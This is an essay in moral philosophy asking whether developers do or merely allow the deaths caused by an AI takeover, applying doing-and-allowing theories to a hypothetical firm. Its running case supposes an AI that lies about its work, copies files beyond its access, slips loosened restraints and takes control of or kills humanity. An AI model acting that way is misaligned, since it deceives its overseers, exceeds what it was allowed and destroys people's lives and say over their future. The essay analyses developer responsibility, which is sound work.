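# Developers' responsibility for deaths in an AI takeover: doing, allowing and double effect

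## What is being asked, and why does the answer matter?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which an AI system gains control over humanity against humanity's will, whether or not it kills people. The developers of such a system would include the firm that trained it, the managers who chose to go ahead and the engineers who did the work. If the system then decided on its own to kill people, its developers would not have fired a weapon or given an order, but the AI would not have existed without them. Did they kill the victims, or did they allow the AI to kill them?

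Moral philosophers have mostly studied the parts of this problem separately. They have written a great deal about the difference between doing harm and allowing it. They have also written about harm that passes through someone else's choice, what the creators of an agent must answer for, and harm that a person foresees but does not want. They mostly had drownings, hospital wards and runaway trolleys in mind. Verdicts on AI developers therefore usually come from applying a general account, and the philosopher who proposed the account might not accept the verdict.

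### A firm that accepts a 10% risk

Suppose a firm's own staff estimate a 10% chance that its next AI will take over and kill everyone. The firm trains it anyway because it expects large benefits. At first the AI is cut off from other computers, and a person approves each action. Later the firm lifts these restraints and gives the AI wide access and the authority to act without asking. Months later, the staff see warning signs, such as the AI lying about its work and copying files it had no reason to touch. They could switch it off, but they leave it running, and it takes over and kills everyone.

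Nobody at the firm planned the goal that led to this. Developers adjust an AI through training until its behaviour scores well, rather than specifying its goals directly, and what it ends up pursuing can differ from what they meant to reward. In this case, training produced a goal that people stood in the way of.

"Developers" covers both the firm and the people who direct or do its work, and any one of those people may have done only part of what the firm did. The firm trained the AI, freed it and failed to stop it, but an engineer may have helped with the training and left before anyone lifted a restraint.

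A takeover need not kill everyone, or even anyone. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI wholly indifferent to people would destroy them, because it could use the energy in living things and in the sun, and because people left to themselves might build a rival AI. Some of those who replied objected that sparing people would use almost none of such an AI's resources, so even a faint preference for keeping them alive could be enough. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar argument. Its guess is that, if misaligned AIs did take over, about half of the people now living would die in expectation, with outright extinction about 25% likely. These numbers are very speculative, as the notes acknowledge, but they are reason enough to consider a variant of the case in which the AI takes permanent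 control, leaves people alive and gives them no further say in how the world runs. Nobody is killed in this variant, but there is still a grave harm, and one can still ask whether the developers did it or allowed it.

### Two boulders

Philosophers usually explain the difference between doing and allowing harm with a pair of cases, such as these from Fiona Woollard's *If This Is My Body* (2013). A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to a hospital quickly. In Push, a boulder blocks his only route. He pushes it out of the way, and it rolls down a slope and kills Victor, who is trapped there. In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but then he would reach the hospital too late. He drives on, and the boulder kills Victor.

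In both cases, Victor suffers the same death unless Bob gives up his own life. Yet most people think that Bob may drive on but may not push. According to Woollard, the obvious explanation is that Bob does harm to Victor in Push and merely allows harm to him in Non-Interpose. Some people will feel that Bob may do anything to save his own life. In *The New Trolley Problem*, a later paper about driverless cars, Woollard advises them to vary what Bob stands to lose. At some point they should reach a loss, perhaps a leg, that Bob may avoid by letting Victor die but not by killing him.

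Philosophers disagree about what exactly separates Push from Non-Interpose, and their analyses classify harder examples differently. Still, the two boulder cases are enough for a working definition. Someone does harm when they are related to it as Bob is to Victor's death in Push, and allows harm when they are related to it as Bob is in Non-Interpose.

This pair of cases isn't enough to settle the answer for the firm, because a boulder has no will and an AI may have one. Training the AI resembles pushing the boulder, and leaving the AI on resembles refusing to get in the boulder's way, but that difference could matter.

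According to Woollard, we do not typically say that a person has done or allowed a harm when the sequence leading to it ran wholly through another's independent will, and an AI that decides for itself may count as having such a will. Even for driverless cars, which decide much less, Woollard warns against assuming that designing a machine to do harm has the same moral relevance as doing the harm oneself. The firm's case also differs from Bob's because the firm made the AI, whereas Bob found the boulder already in the road.

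### Three distinctions to keep apart

People at the firm may have killed even though none of them intended the deaths. A driver who runs someone over without noticing, for example, has killed a person without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* pairs this example with someone who lets a child drown to inherit his fortune. That person intends the death but only allows it. Intention matters more directly to the doctrine of double effect, a separate principle with its own conditions.

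The 10% figure does not settle whether the firm kills or lets die either. People sometimes use "allow" to mean "make possible" and reserve "do" for "make certain". But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a poisoner whose doses had a 20% chance of failing has still killed the victim if they work. And someone who merely lets a plant die can make its death certain, if nobody else could water it. The firm's odds of causing death were much lower than the poisoner's, but the same reasoning seems to apply: if the deaths come about, their being unlikely does not turn a killing into a letting die. The odds do affect how reckless the gamble was.

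The difference between acting and failing to act is easy to mistake for the difference between doing and allowing harm, because we call any action "doing something". Woollard separates them with a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan. A man will become disfigured unless he has an expensive operation within a week. He seizes a rich stranger's wallet, which holds enough to pay for it. The stranger chases him and takes the wallet back, and the man becomes disfigured. The stranger acted, but only allowed the harm. Philippa Foot, who began the modern debate, gave an opposite example, in which an actor who fails to turn up spoils the performance and does not merely allow something else to spoil it. So the firm cannot clear itself of doing harm in the final stage just by saying that its staff took no action, and a critic cannot show that lifting the restraints was doing harm just by pointing out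 that somebody had to type a command.

### What depends on the answer

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In an example from Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II*, you can rescue either George from a fire or both Fred and Frieda. You may leave George to die in order to save the other two, but you may not run him over, even if that is the only way to reach them in time.

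In the running case, whether the firm does harm or allows it affects how strong its reasons have to be. Suppose the AI would probably cure diseases that will otherwise kill millions of people. That benefit might excuse the firm from preventing some harm but be far too small to justify doing the same harm. The distinction also affects how the firm's responsibility compares with everyone else's. If there were no moral difference between doing and allowing, an official who had the same knowledge as the people who built the AI, and could have stopped the project with the same sacrifice, would be as responsible as they are.

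Warren Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, argued that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it because people's rights against interference take more to override than their rights to help. If others could destroy my body whenever they stood to gain more than I stood to lose, he reasoned, my own say would count for nothing, and my body would in effect belong to the community. This argument has some force against a firm that risks everyone's life without asking them, although it concerns harm itself and would need extending to cover risk. Frances Howard-Snyder pointed out that Quinn shows people need some protection against being sacrificed for the general good, but does not identify what makes rights against interference the appropriate protection.

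The best-known attack on the doctrine comes from James Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones stands to gain in the same way and plans the same murder, but as he enters the bathroom he sees the child slip, hit his head and fall face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the head back under if he needs to, and the child drowns without his help. Rachels asks whether Jones behaved any better than Smith because he only let the child die. If letting die were less bad in itself, "I only let him die" should carry at least a little weight as a defence, but it seems to carry none. Rachels concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance.

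The pair is persuasive about Smith and Jones but much less so about the doctrine. Shelly Kagan observed that the same method gives the opposite result with other examples, including the boulders, and that a factor that matters in one setting can be overwhelmed by others elsewhere. Richard Trammell compared the method to tasting two wines, both mixed with green persimmon juice, where failing to tell them apart does not show that they are the same wine.

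Quinn's reply goes further, because it explains why Smith and Jones seem equally bad. The doctrine is about what it takes to justify an act, not how bad unjustified acts are. In his example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, your right to keep the police out of your home is easier to override than your right to keep out an ordinary citizen, since the police more often have a good enough reason to enter. But when the police break in without one, the wrong is at least as bad. Quinn writes that blame "depends very much more on motive and expected harm" than on how easily the right can be overridden. Smith and Jones had the same motive and expected the same death, and neither had anything close to a justification.

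A developer that sees clear signs of a coming takeover but leaves the AI on to protect its revenue resembles Jones, and saying that it only allowed the deaths does little to excuse it. If a developer did kill people, we would still need to know what its staff expected and why they went ahead before judging how much blame it deserves.

### Permissibility, blame and repair

Quinn's reply depends on separating whether an act was permissible from how much blame the agent deserves for it. A third question is who has to make up for the harm. The three answers often go together, but they need not. An engineer misled by managers about the risk might take part in something impermissible yet deserve very little blame. A person who breaks a neighbour's window through no fault of their own may still owe the neighbour a new one.

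Frances Kamm has suggested that the distinction between doing and allowing harm may affect what a person can be made to give up to undo the harm, even where it seems not to affect how much they are to blame. Suppose that killing Smith or Jones in the bathtub cases could bring the dead child back to life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of her view, it would be permissible to kill Smith, who drowned his cousin, but not Jones, who let his cousin drown. Not everyone will share that intuition, but if it is sound, it suggests that a developer who did the harm could be made to bear heavier losses to stop or reverse a takeover than a bystander who merely let it happen.

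*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' duties to regulate AI, explains that when someone violates the right to life, human rights law requires states to hold those at fault accountable and give the victims redress. Designers could not plead that their system was too complex to predict, because they knew this when they went ahead. The paper holds that proceeding despite a grave risk should increase their responsibility. It concedes that the point may look moot if an AI ended humanity, and for redress that seems right, because nobody would be left to provide or receive it. In the variant, survivors would have a claim, but the firm that owes them redress would have lost its power along with everybody else. Liability would therefore have to work mainly beforehand, by making developers more careful. The question of whether the firm may proceed is not moot in the same way, because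 the firm faces it before each step, while everyone is still alive.

A consequentialist, who judges acts by how good their outcomes are, gives the labels no weight of their own. On this view, the firm should compare what is likely to happen if it takes each step with what is likely to happen if it doesn't. If training the AI and leaving it on had the same risks and benefits relative to their alternatives, they would be equally right or wrong. Labels can still matter indirectly, because a society may go better if people follow strict rules against killing than if they calculate the consequences each time. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, reasons partly in this way in an online exchange about such rules. He broadly accepts the rule against murder, partly because it maintains a social contract. But he proposes an exception for people who face a realistic chance of disaster anyway, which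 would let them act if they believe they can lower that chance, even if a side effect is to raise it in some other way.

Kamm describes a case that poses a problem for consequentialists. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander could turn it onto a side track where it would kill five others. Five people die either way, so a consequentialist should be indifferent. Yet it seems clear that the bystander must not turn the trolley. A consequentialist can reply that meddling for no gain is a bad habit and that our intuitions reflect this. But this reply bases the objection on habits, when the bystander seems to owe it to the five people on the side track not to turn the trolley towards them.

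## Is building the AI a way of killing?

If doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, the firm should worry most about its decision to train the AI, because that decision looks the most like pushing the boulder. Whether the likeness holds depends on what makes pushing different from driving past. Philippa Foot, Warren Quinn, Jonathan Bennett and Fiona Woollard have each given an account of the difference that is detailed enough to apply to the firm.

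### Who started it?

In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot begins with coroners' verdicts. A coroner who says what somebody died of picks out one chain of events, such as poison going into a drink, the victim swallowing it and the heart stopping. Foot calls the person who began that chain, here whoever put the poison in the drink, "the agent" of the death. Anyone who sustains the chain, by keeping it going when it would otherwise have stopped, is also an agent. Someone who could have broken the chain but didn't has only allowed the death. Foot also counts removing an obstacle that was holding the chain back as allowing. Other philosophers dispute this, and their disagreement matters more for the firm's later decision to lift the AI's restraints than for its decision to build the AI.

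She is not trying to define "kill". She points out that having someone killed is not strictly killing them, but seems just the same morally. So the fact that the firm killed no one directly would do little to excuse it.

One of Foot's examples comes close to the firm's position. She says that we may not knowingly expose one person to deadly fumes while manufacturing a substance that would save many, even if the poisoning is a side effect. In trying to make something useful, the firm also creates a danger. It can't easily defend this by appealing to the lives that its AI might save. Foot thinks that we may divert a flood towards an area where fewer people will drown, but may not start a flood to stop a fire, even if the fire would kill more people. Training a dangerous AI in order to cure diseases that are already killing people looks like starting a flood to stop the fire.

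So Foot's account seems to make the firm the agent of the deaths. But it is hard to say where a fatal chain begins. Foot admits problems about chains that would have been harmless without special circumstances or something that somebody did later. The firm's AI might never have hurt anyone if it had stayed behind its restraints. A manager who left after training could say the fatal chain began months later, when someone gave the AI wide access or when the AI formed its plan.

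Asking whether the danger existed before the person acted isn't enough either. Woollard's survey *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* discusses Quinn's example of a man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends instead, and the neighbour dies. He has let the neighbour die, although it would be odd to say that the neighbour was in danger before he left. Woollard concludes that the order of events doesn't matter. A person merely allows harm if the chain leading to it is "appropriately independent" of what they do. But Foot never explains what that independence is. It can't mean that the person's conduct made no difference, because someone who lets another die could usually have saved them.

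On any reasonable reading, the AI's existence depends on the people who trained it, but its decision to kill might be independent of them if it can make its own decisions. Foot's discussion of chains of events doesn't settle whether the AI has that kind of agency.

### Quinn's train

For Quinn, a person does harm if their most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if it is an inaction. Suppose, for example, that a mountain rescue worker is driving two badly injured men to hospital and passes a third man, Charlie, in the path of a rolling boulder. Driving on is an action, but it helps to explain Charlie's death only because it explains why the worker didn't stop to save him. The failure to save him is the more direct contribution, so the worker has allowed him to die.

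The firm contributed to the deaths by training the AI and later by leaving it on. On Quinn's definition, leaving it on doesn't seem to be the more direct contribution, though the firm might argue that it is because it came closer to the deaths in time. The training explains the deaths by supplying the AI that did the killing, not merely by explaining why the staff failed to switch it off. If so, the training is a harmful action in its own right, whatever the firm did or failed to do afterwards.

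Quinn also thinks people can do harm without acting, if an object acts for them. In a case he calls Rescue III, a train is carrying you to save five people who will die if you are late. You notice someone trapped on the track ahead. You could pull the cord to stop the train, but freeing that person would take too long for you to save the five. You leave the cord alone, and the train runs the person over. Quinn believes you have killed, because you could have stopped the train and you wanted it to go on. He calls this "a kind of complicity". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn would not count your inaction as killing if you had left the cord alone for some other reason and would not have minded someone else pulling it.

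An AI that takes over seems to fall outside this rule. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper on how developers can prevent severe harm from advanced AI, defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developers' intent. It uses "knowingly" broadly, to mean that the AI causes harm for a reason its designers would not endorse, and that this reason lies in the AI or its training rather than in circumstances hidden from it. For example, if an AI jokes about death without knowing that the listener is at a funeral, the joke is a mistake and doesn't count as misalignment. When an AI misaligned in this sense kills people, its developers did not intend it to, so Quinn's condition about intention fails. The condition about control also fails once the AI can prevent anyone from stopping it.

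This does not help the firm much, because Quinn needs the rule only for people who did not act. Without the rule, the passenger in Rescue III would count as having merely let someone die, since the passenger didn't start the train, whereas the firm did start its AI. Someone who pushes a boulder down a slope has killed the person it hits at the bottom, even if they couldn't control it on the way down and didn't want it to hit anyone.

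The rule may be wrong in any case. Woollard gives two counterexamples. In the first, a log is rolling down a hill towards my enemy. I could stop it with a large stone, but I want him hurt, so I do nothing. I seem only to have allowed the harm, even though I intended it. In the second, my car skids towards a pedestrian while I am driving, and I am too distracted or frightened to swerve. If the car hits the pedestrian, we would still say that I did the harm, even though I didn't intend it.

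Quinn could reply to the first example that being able to block a log is not the same as controlling it. The skidding car is harder for him, because it appears to show that a person can do harm through an object without intending the harm. Woollard explains this by saying that we identify drivers with their cars, almost as if the cars were extensions of their bodies. If we identified a firm with its AI in that way, the firm could count as having killed even if nobody there meant the AI to kill.

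A more basic complaint about Quinn's account is that he never explains what makes something an action. Bennett asked why failing to help isn't an action, and why we shouldn't describe pushing a boulder as not leaving it where it was. The firm's managers could use this gap to say that people died because the firm failed to give the AI a proper concern for them, which makes the training sound like an inaction.

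### Counting the alternatives

In his lectures *Morality and Consequences*, Bennett (1980) tried to distinguish doing from allowing in a way that doesn't depend on how the conduct is worded. He describes three ways in which a vehicle might roll over a cliff: John pushes it, kicks away a rock that would have stopped it, or fails to put a nearby rock in its path. To classify each case, he looks for the least informative fact about John's conduct that is enough, given the circumstances, to tell us that the vehicle will be destroyed. In the last case, we need to know only that John didn't move the rock. In the other two, we need to know something specific that he did.

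Bennett measures how informative a fact is by picturing every way John could have moved his body as a point in a square. "John pushed the vehicle" is true at only a few points, so it is a positive fact, while "John did not move the rock" is true at almost all of them, so it is a negative one. Roughly, a person's relation to a harm is positive if most of the ways they could have behaved would have avoided the harm, and negative if most would not.

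The training is an extreme case of a positive relation. It takes an enormous number of specific steps, and almost anything else that the staff could have done with those months would not have produced this AI. Changing the description makes no difference, because "the firm failed to train a safe AI" isn't enough to tell us that anyone will die. It is also true of firms that make furniture. We have to add that the firm trained an unsafe one, which is a specific thing to do. (A single engineer whose colleagues would have finished without them is harder to place, and so is a firm with a determined rival.)

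However, Bennett's positive cases include more than killings. In one, a woman dies because I hired or forced somebody else to kill her, though I didn't kill her myself. He wanted his distinction to cover such cases and postponed discussing the moral difference between killing someone and hiring a killer. So we can conclude at most that people died because of something the firm did. This leaves open whether the firm killed them, given that the AI chose to kill them.

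The usual objection to Bennett's test relies on cases in which someone stays still. In an example of Quinn's, if Henry stays completely motionless, a speck of dust will settle on an electric circuit and cause an explosion that kills Bill. Any movement would prevent this. Since most of the ways Henry could behave would save Bill, Bennett's test counts Henry's relation to the death as positive if he keeps still. Yet most people think that he merely allows it. If we reverse the setup, so that any movement causes the explosion, Bennett's test counts waving an arm as negative, although it seems an obvious way to kill Bill.

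Bennett replied that our intuitions about stillness are unreliable, because in ordinary life keeping still hardly ever brings about anything in particular. He also described someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and suffocates her by not moving, which does look like doing harm. These puzzles are a problem for the test in general, but they don't affect how it applies to the training, which involved a great deal of movement and which the developers could easily have avoided by moving in some other way.

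Bennett thought the difference between positive and negative had no moral importance. He suggested that we tend to judge killing more harshly because people can usually avoid it easily, by doing almost anything else, while saving someone tends to take effort. If he is right, the firm's conduct is no worse for being a positive case, though it may still be very bad because declining to train an AI takes so little effort. Woollard accepts much of Bennett's way of counting but thinks it reveals something morally important. A rule that requires you to do one specific thing puts your body at someone else's disposal, whereas a rule against one specific thing leaves you free to do everything else. A rule against training this AI would leave the firm's staff free to work on nearly anything else, including safer AIs.

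### An unbroken chain

Woollard returns to Foot's idea of a chain of events and tries to say what counts as a link. When Bob pushes the boulder, it rolls down the slope and hits Victor. Woollard calls these facts substantial because they are about something happening. The fact that no wall protected Victor is merely a background condition. A fact about an absence normally counts as substantial only if it goes against what everybody takes for granted. A person does harm if an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from their conduct to an effect on something that belongs to the victim, such as the victim's body.

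The causal chain from the firm to the deaths looks unbroken. The staff trained the AI, it acquired a goal that people stood in the way of, it acted on that goal, and people died. If we set aside Woollard's proviso about harm that comes about wholly through another's independent will, the firm did the harm rather than allowing it.

Someone might argue that an absence breaks the chain, since the AI killed people because it had no concern for them. Whether this absence matters depends on what people take for granted, and Jacob Blair has argued that such expectations are a poor guide. In an example from Woollard's book, a woman tired of car thieves removes the brake cable from her own car, and a thief who steals it crashes and dies. She seems to have done harm, and Woollard can say so because people take it for granted that cars have brakes. In *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015),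 a review of the book, Blair imagines a place where owners often remove their brake cables and thieves know it. People there don't take brakes for granted, so the woman would count as merely allowing the thief's death, although she did the same thing.

The same could happen with AI. If firms regularly released AIs whose goals nobody could vouch for, and everyone came to expect it, a firm could, absurdly, go from counting as doing harm to counting as allowing it just because its bad practice had become common.

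Woollard could give a better answer, which Blair reports in connection with another case. A man pushes a car with someone inside, and it starts a landslide that sweeps away a rock that would have stopped the car. Woollard told Blair that the loss of the rock does not make this a case of allowing harm. If someone else had removed the rock, the death would still have depended on the push. Similarly, if someone outside the firm had made the AI indifferent to people, say by tampering with its training data, the deaths would still have depended on the firm building the AI.

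Blair objects that ordinary stabbings also kill through an absence. A knife in the heart kills by stopping the flow of blood to the brain, and the death depends on the stabber only because that stoppage does. This matters here because an AI indifferent to people might kill them mainly by depriving them of things they need, such as food or warmth. Woollard could perhaps reply that the blood belongs to the victim. On Woollard's account, taking away a protection that belongs to the victim counts as doing harm, and the victim's belongings include unclaimed natural resources that the victim is obviously using. That seems to cover the air people breathe and the sunlight on their crops.

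### When a person does what a machine does

So far the question has been whether the firm did harm by making the AI. A different question is whether what the AI did counts as the firm's own doing. Bob kills Victor by pushing the boulder, whether or not the boulder's movements count as Bob's own. But the owner of a driverless car may be asleep in the back when it hits someone. If the owner did harm at all, it was because the car's behaviour somehow counted as the owner's.

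Woollard takes up this problem in the driverless car paper. The rule against doing harm protects us from other people but not from weather such as lightning, which doesn't violate anyone's rights. A driverless car isn't quite like a person or lightning, so it isn't obvious whether the rule covers it.

Three philosophers whom Woollard discusses, Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves, treat such machines as more like the weather. They argue that since a machine cannot deserve praise or blame, the only moral question about its behaviour is how good or bad the results are, and the best machines would simply bring about the best results. They still think there are limits on what designers may do. They find it hard to see why designing and deploying a machine that will kill Agatha is less wrong than killing her directly, because the programmer's intentional action is so clearly connected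 to her death. Woollard observes that they are discussing people who deliberately program a machine to violate rights, and might not say the same about people who fail to program it not to. The firm is in the second group, since nobody there chose the AI's goal.

Woollard thinks we know how to treat ordinary cars only because we have lived with them for so long. A driver counts as doing what the car does, even while sitting frozen at the wheel. Nobody has exactly that relation to a driverless car. If the car isn't an agent, there may be no fact yet about who, if anyone, is doing harm when it runs somebody over. We may need conventions about which people count as doing what the car does. Or we could treat the car as an agent, so that the rule against doing harm applies to its behaviour even if no human counts as having done the harm.

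Woollard argues that a convention could settle who has killed whom, though this may seem suspicious. On this view, something similar has already happened with ordinary cars, and the rule really does apply once the practice is in place. Some conventions would be worse than others, because they would have bad practical consequences or stretch the idea of action until it made no sense. Applying the rule to machines at least has a point, whereas a right not to be rained on would either be meaningless or require other people to hold umbrellas over us.

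No settled convention makes an AI's acts the acts of the firm that trained it, so the firm's critics can't appeal to one. People worked out the conventions about drivers over a great many journeys and accidents, but after an AI had killed everyone, nobody would be left to work out a convention about AIs. The firm still can't use the missing convention as a defence, because the case against the training rests on what the staff themselves did when they made something dangerous, just as the case against Bob rests on the push.

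The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that if people can still adjust a machine's settings and switch it off, we should see it as working under their supervision, and can hold them responsible for what it does, as we do the person at the top of a hierarchy. This fits the firm's AI well at first, when somebody approves each of its actions. It fits less well as the firm gives the AI more freedom, and it no longer fits once the takeover has succeeded. On this account, the firm would be most closely tied to the AI's behaviour while the AI was harmless, and least closely tied when it killed. That is a good reason not to make responsibility depend entirely on control at the time of the harm, just as a driver who jumps out of a moving car is still responsible for where it goes.

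Despite this uncertainty, Woollard, in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, rejects the simplest way out, which is that the rule against doing harm doesn't apply to machines. Suppose a trolley is taking a passenger to hospital and an innocent person is trapped on the track ahead. If the driver stops, the passenger will die, and if the driver goes on, the trolley will crush the person on the track. The driver must stop. If the trolley is instead a driverless car on a very narrow road, with a pedestrian trapped ahead, the car should stop too. The most natural explanation is the same in both cases: going on would be doing harm. Woollard credits an earlier version of the car example to Frances Kamm. It seems equally unacceptable for an AI to kill people in the course of curing a disease, and for its makers to say that no rule against harming applied because only a machine was involved.

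### "We only failed to make it safe"

The firm's managers can still insist that their fault was an omission. They never told the AI to kill and only failed to train it not to, and failing to prevent something sounds like allowing it.

Most harmful actions include an omission. A driver who runs someone over has also failed to brake, but the driver did not merely allow the harm. An omission can even start a harmful sequence by itself, which is how Woollard, in *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008), accounts for Foot's absent actor.

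Even if we accept the managers' description and treat the missing safety training as something they allowed, they still need a reason why they were permitted to allow it. The usual reason is that requiring people to prevent harm would make too great a claim on their own bodies and belongings. Woollard's discussion of driverless cars suggests that this reason is weak here.

Woollard considers a case from the philosopher Geoff Keeling. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car could brake and let the crash happen, or accelerate into the motorcyclist and save the crowd. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. If the car is empty, Woollard asks, on whom would it be too demanding? Nobody would have to risk their body. The programmers have to make the car respond to such situations in one way or another, so requiring them to make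 it respond in a particular way need not ask any more of them. (With passengers aboard the case changes, because the car carries them into danger as it moves. Woollard thinks that what protects them then is closer to a rule against harming them than to a permission for them not to help.)

An AI firm is in the programmers' position. Its staff are already shaping the AI's behaviour, so requiring them to make that behaviour safe doesn't mean making them interrupt their own lives to rescue a stranger. Woollard allows that a requirement can be too demanding if it is too technically difficult, and the firm may say that nobody knows how to make such an AI reliably safe, which may well be true. But Woollard also says that what we can require depends partly on what makers have to accept as a condition of putting their cars on the road. A carmaker that can't make working brakes can't be blamed for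 failing to make them, but it still has no excuse for selling cars without them.

### Whose reasons are they?

Woollard sorts defences of the rule against doing harm by whether they appeal to the victim or the agent. Foot and Quinn appeal to the victim's right that others not interfere. Samuel Scheffler appeals to the agent, arguing that people cannot hold themselves to moral requirements at all without taking special responsibility for what they do, as opposed to what they fail to prevent. Woollard appeals to both, arguing that nothing would truly belong to us unless we were both protected from harm and permitted to allow it.

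Kamm points out that this difference matters for machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human agent can, so reasons that come from the victim arguably apply to both in the same way. Reasons that come from the agent's personal point of view might not apply to a machine that has no experiences and so lacks one.

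If the rule against killing exists for the victims' sake, then the AI's victims suffer what the rule is meant to prevent, whether or not the AI has any inner life. They could also complain about the people who exposed them to it. If the rule depends on the agent's point of view, an AI without one might have no special reason to avoid killing. But the developers do have points of view, and they have to answer for what they do themselves, including training the AI. The two rationales have different implications for what sort of AI to build. A developer who accepted only reasons of Scheffler's kind could perhaps think it acceptable for a machine to kill one person to save five, while a developer who took the victims' claims seriously could not. Neither rationale permits developers to build an AI that they think has a 10% chance of killing everyone and then treat its killings as no more their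 responsibility than deaths in an earthquake.

### Losing power but not life

Most of the analyses extend easily to the variant of the running case in which the AI takes permanent control and kills nobody. Foot says that a person can be the agent of a harm other than death. Quinn's question about the most direct contribution applies to any harm, and Bennett's test applies to any outcome. If the firm does harm by training an AI that kills people, on these accounts it also does harm by training one that strips them of power.

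Foot's remarks on property suggest a limit to this. She says we may not deprive someone of what they own, but we need not help them keep it. An AI that seizes a country's weapons and power stations deprives people of something, and the firm that built it began the process. An official who could have helped people stay in charge, but did not, has only failed to help them keep what they had.

Woollard's account is harder to apply, because it says that doing harm involves an effect on something that belongs to the victim, most clearly the victim's body. Other things can belong to us too, even a rented car, but Woollard thinks our protection is weaker for them than for our bodies and minds. So a takeover that deprived people of their homes and savings would count as doing harm to them, though it would be somewhat easier for a firm to justify than a takeover that killed them.

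It is less clear whether a say in how the world runs can belong to someone. Woollard says a thing belongs to a person only if it is theirs to use in a way that gives them special authority over it, whether or not they need it more than others do. A vote seems to qualify. Humanity's control over its own future is harder to classify, since no one person has special authority over it. Woollard deliberately leaves open what belongs to us, so the account could fit either view.

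Woollard discusses a rare and beautiful tree, which belongs to nobody in the relevant sense because a tree owns nothing, not even its own trunk. Destroying it is bad, but one may destroy one such tree to save several others, whereas one may not kill a person to save several others. If humanity's control over its future were like the tree, the firm could justify risking it whenever the expected benefits were large enough. This seems too easy, because adults who permanently lost all say over their society would feel that somebody had wronged *them*, and not just that the world had lost something valuable.

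A defender of Woollard could reply that people under an AI's permanent control would keep the use of their bodies only as long as the AI let them. But Woollard's rule forbids actual interference with what is ours, and an AI that could confine everybody but never does has not interfered with anyone's body. A takeover by force would involve plenty of interference. If the AI gained control without force, and governments stopped responding to what their citizens wanted, people would lose just as much power, but it would be much harder to find anything belonging to a particular person that the AI had taken.

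## What if the developer lifts a restraint or fails to switch the AI off?

After training its AI, the firm makes two more decisions before anyone dies. It lifts the restraints, and later it leaves the AI on despite the warning signs. A manager who joined after the training might be responsible for only these two decisions. Lifting the restraints seems closer to kicking away a rock that was holding back a boulder than to pushing the boulder. Leaving the AI on seems like watching a boulder roll towards someone after setting it in motion yourself.

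### Taking away a barrier

Philosophers disagree about how to classify removing a barrier that would have stopped a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several cases that seem to call for different answers. In Burning Building, someone leaps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath, then leaves. The jumper's enemy takes the net away, and the jumper dies. In Hospital, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more patients arrive who will die without it. The doctor disconnects the first patient, who dies, to save the five. In Gallows, an innocent man stands on a trap door with a noose around his neck, and somebody pulls the lever that opens it.

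The enemy, the person at the lever and the doctor all removed something that was keeping a person alive. But the first two seem to have killed, while the doctor seems only to have let a patient die.

Quinn and Bennett count every such removal as doing harm, because the harm results from something the agent does. On their view, the firm does harm when it lifts the restraints, just as it did when it trained the AI. An observation by Jonathan Schaffer supports them. In many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet by removing a barrier, so if removing barriers only allowed harm, many shootings would not be killings. But Quinn and Bennett have to explain why the doctor doesn't seem to have killed anyone. They face the same difficulty in a case where your accountant has full control of your money. Because of a misunderstanding, the accountant is about to sign away a tenth of your income to save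 people in a poor village, and you phone to forbid it. Although phoning is an action, you seem only to have declined to help.

Samuel Rickless takes the opposite view, that removing a barrier to an existing threat is always a way of allowing harm. Philosophers usually trace this view to Foot, though Woollard reads her differently (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025, *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). Rickless thinks the enemy's malice misleads us in Burning Building. If the firefighter moved the net to catch five other people, we would say that the firefighter failed to save the first jumper, and Rickless would say the same of a passer-by who moved it for that reason. In Gallows, nothing was threatening the man until somebody pulled the lever, so Rickless counts pulling it as starting a harmful sequence, which is doing harm.

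This explanation makes it hard for the firm to defend itself with Rickless's view. If the AI would have done nothing dangerous until it got wide access, the case resembles that of the man on the trap door. Lifting the AI's restraints would start the threat, and so would be doing harm. If the AI was already trying to get out, the case resembles that of a rolling boulder with a rock in its path. Lifting the restraints would then merely allow harm, but the firm had started the threat by training the AI. Rickless's view might help someone who freed a dangerous AI that other people had built, but it can't clear a firm that both built the AI and freed it.

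### Whose safeguard was it?

McMahan and Woollard think that some removals are doings and others are allowings. On McMahan's account, someone who removes a barrier merely allows harm if they provided the barrier and it either needs their continuing help or hasn't started to work yet. Otherwise they do harm. The doctor was providing the respirator and would have had to keep providing it, so he or she allowed a death. The enemy killed the jumper because the enemy hadn't provided the net. The firefighter who moves the net to save five people did provide it, and nobody has landed in it yet, so the firefighter merely allows the first jumper to die.

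The firm provided both restraints on the AI. Having a person approve each action takes constant work, so on McMahan's account the firm merely allows harm if it stops. Cutting the AI off from other computers may need no further effort once done. In that case, reconnecting it is doing harm if the barrier is already operating, which presumably means that the AI has tried to get past it and failed, but merely allowing harm if the AI hasn't tried yet. An engineer who joined last week and lifts a restraint for the firm would probably get the same verdict as the firm, because McMahan accepts that one person can act on another's behalf.

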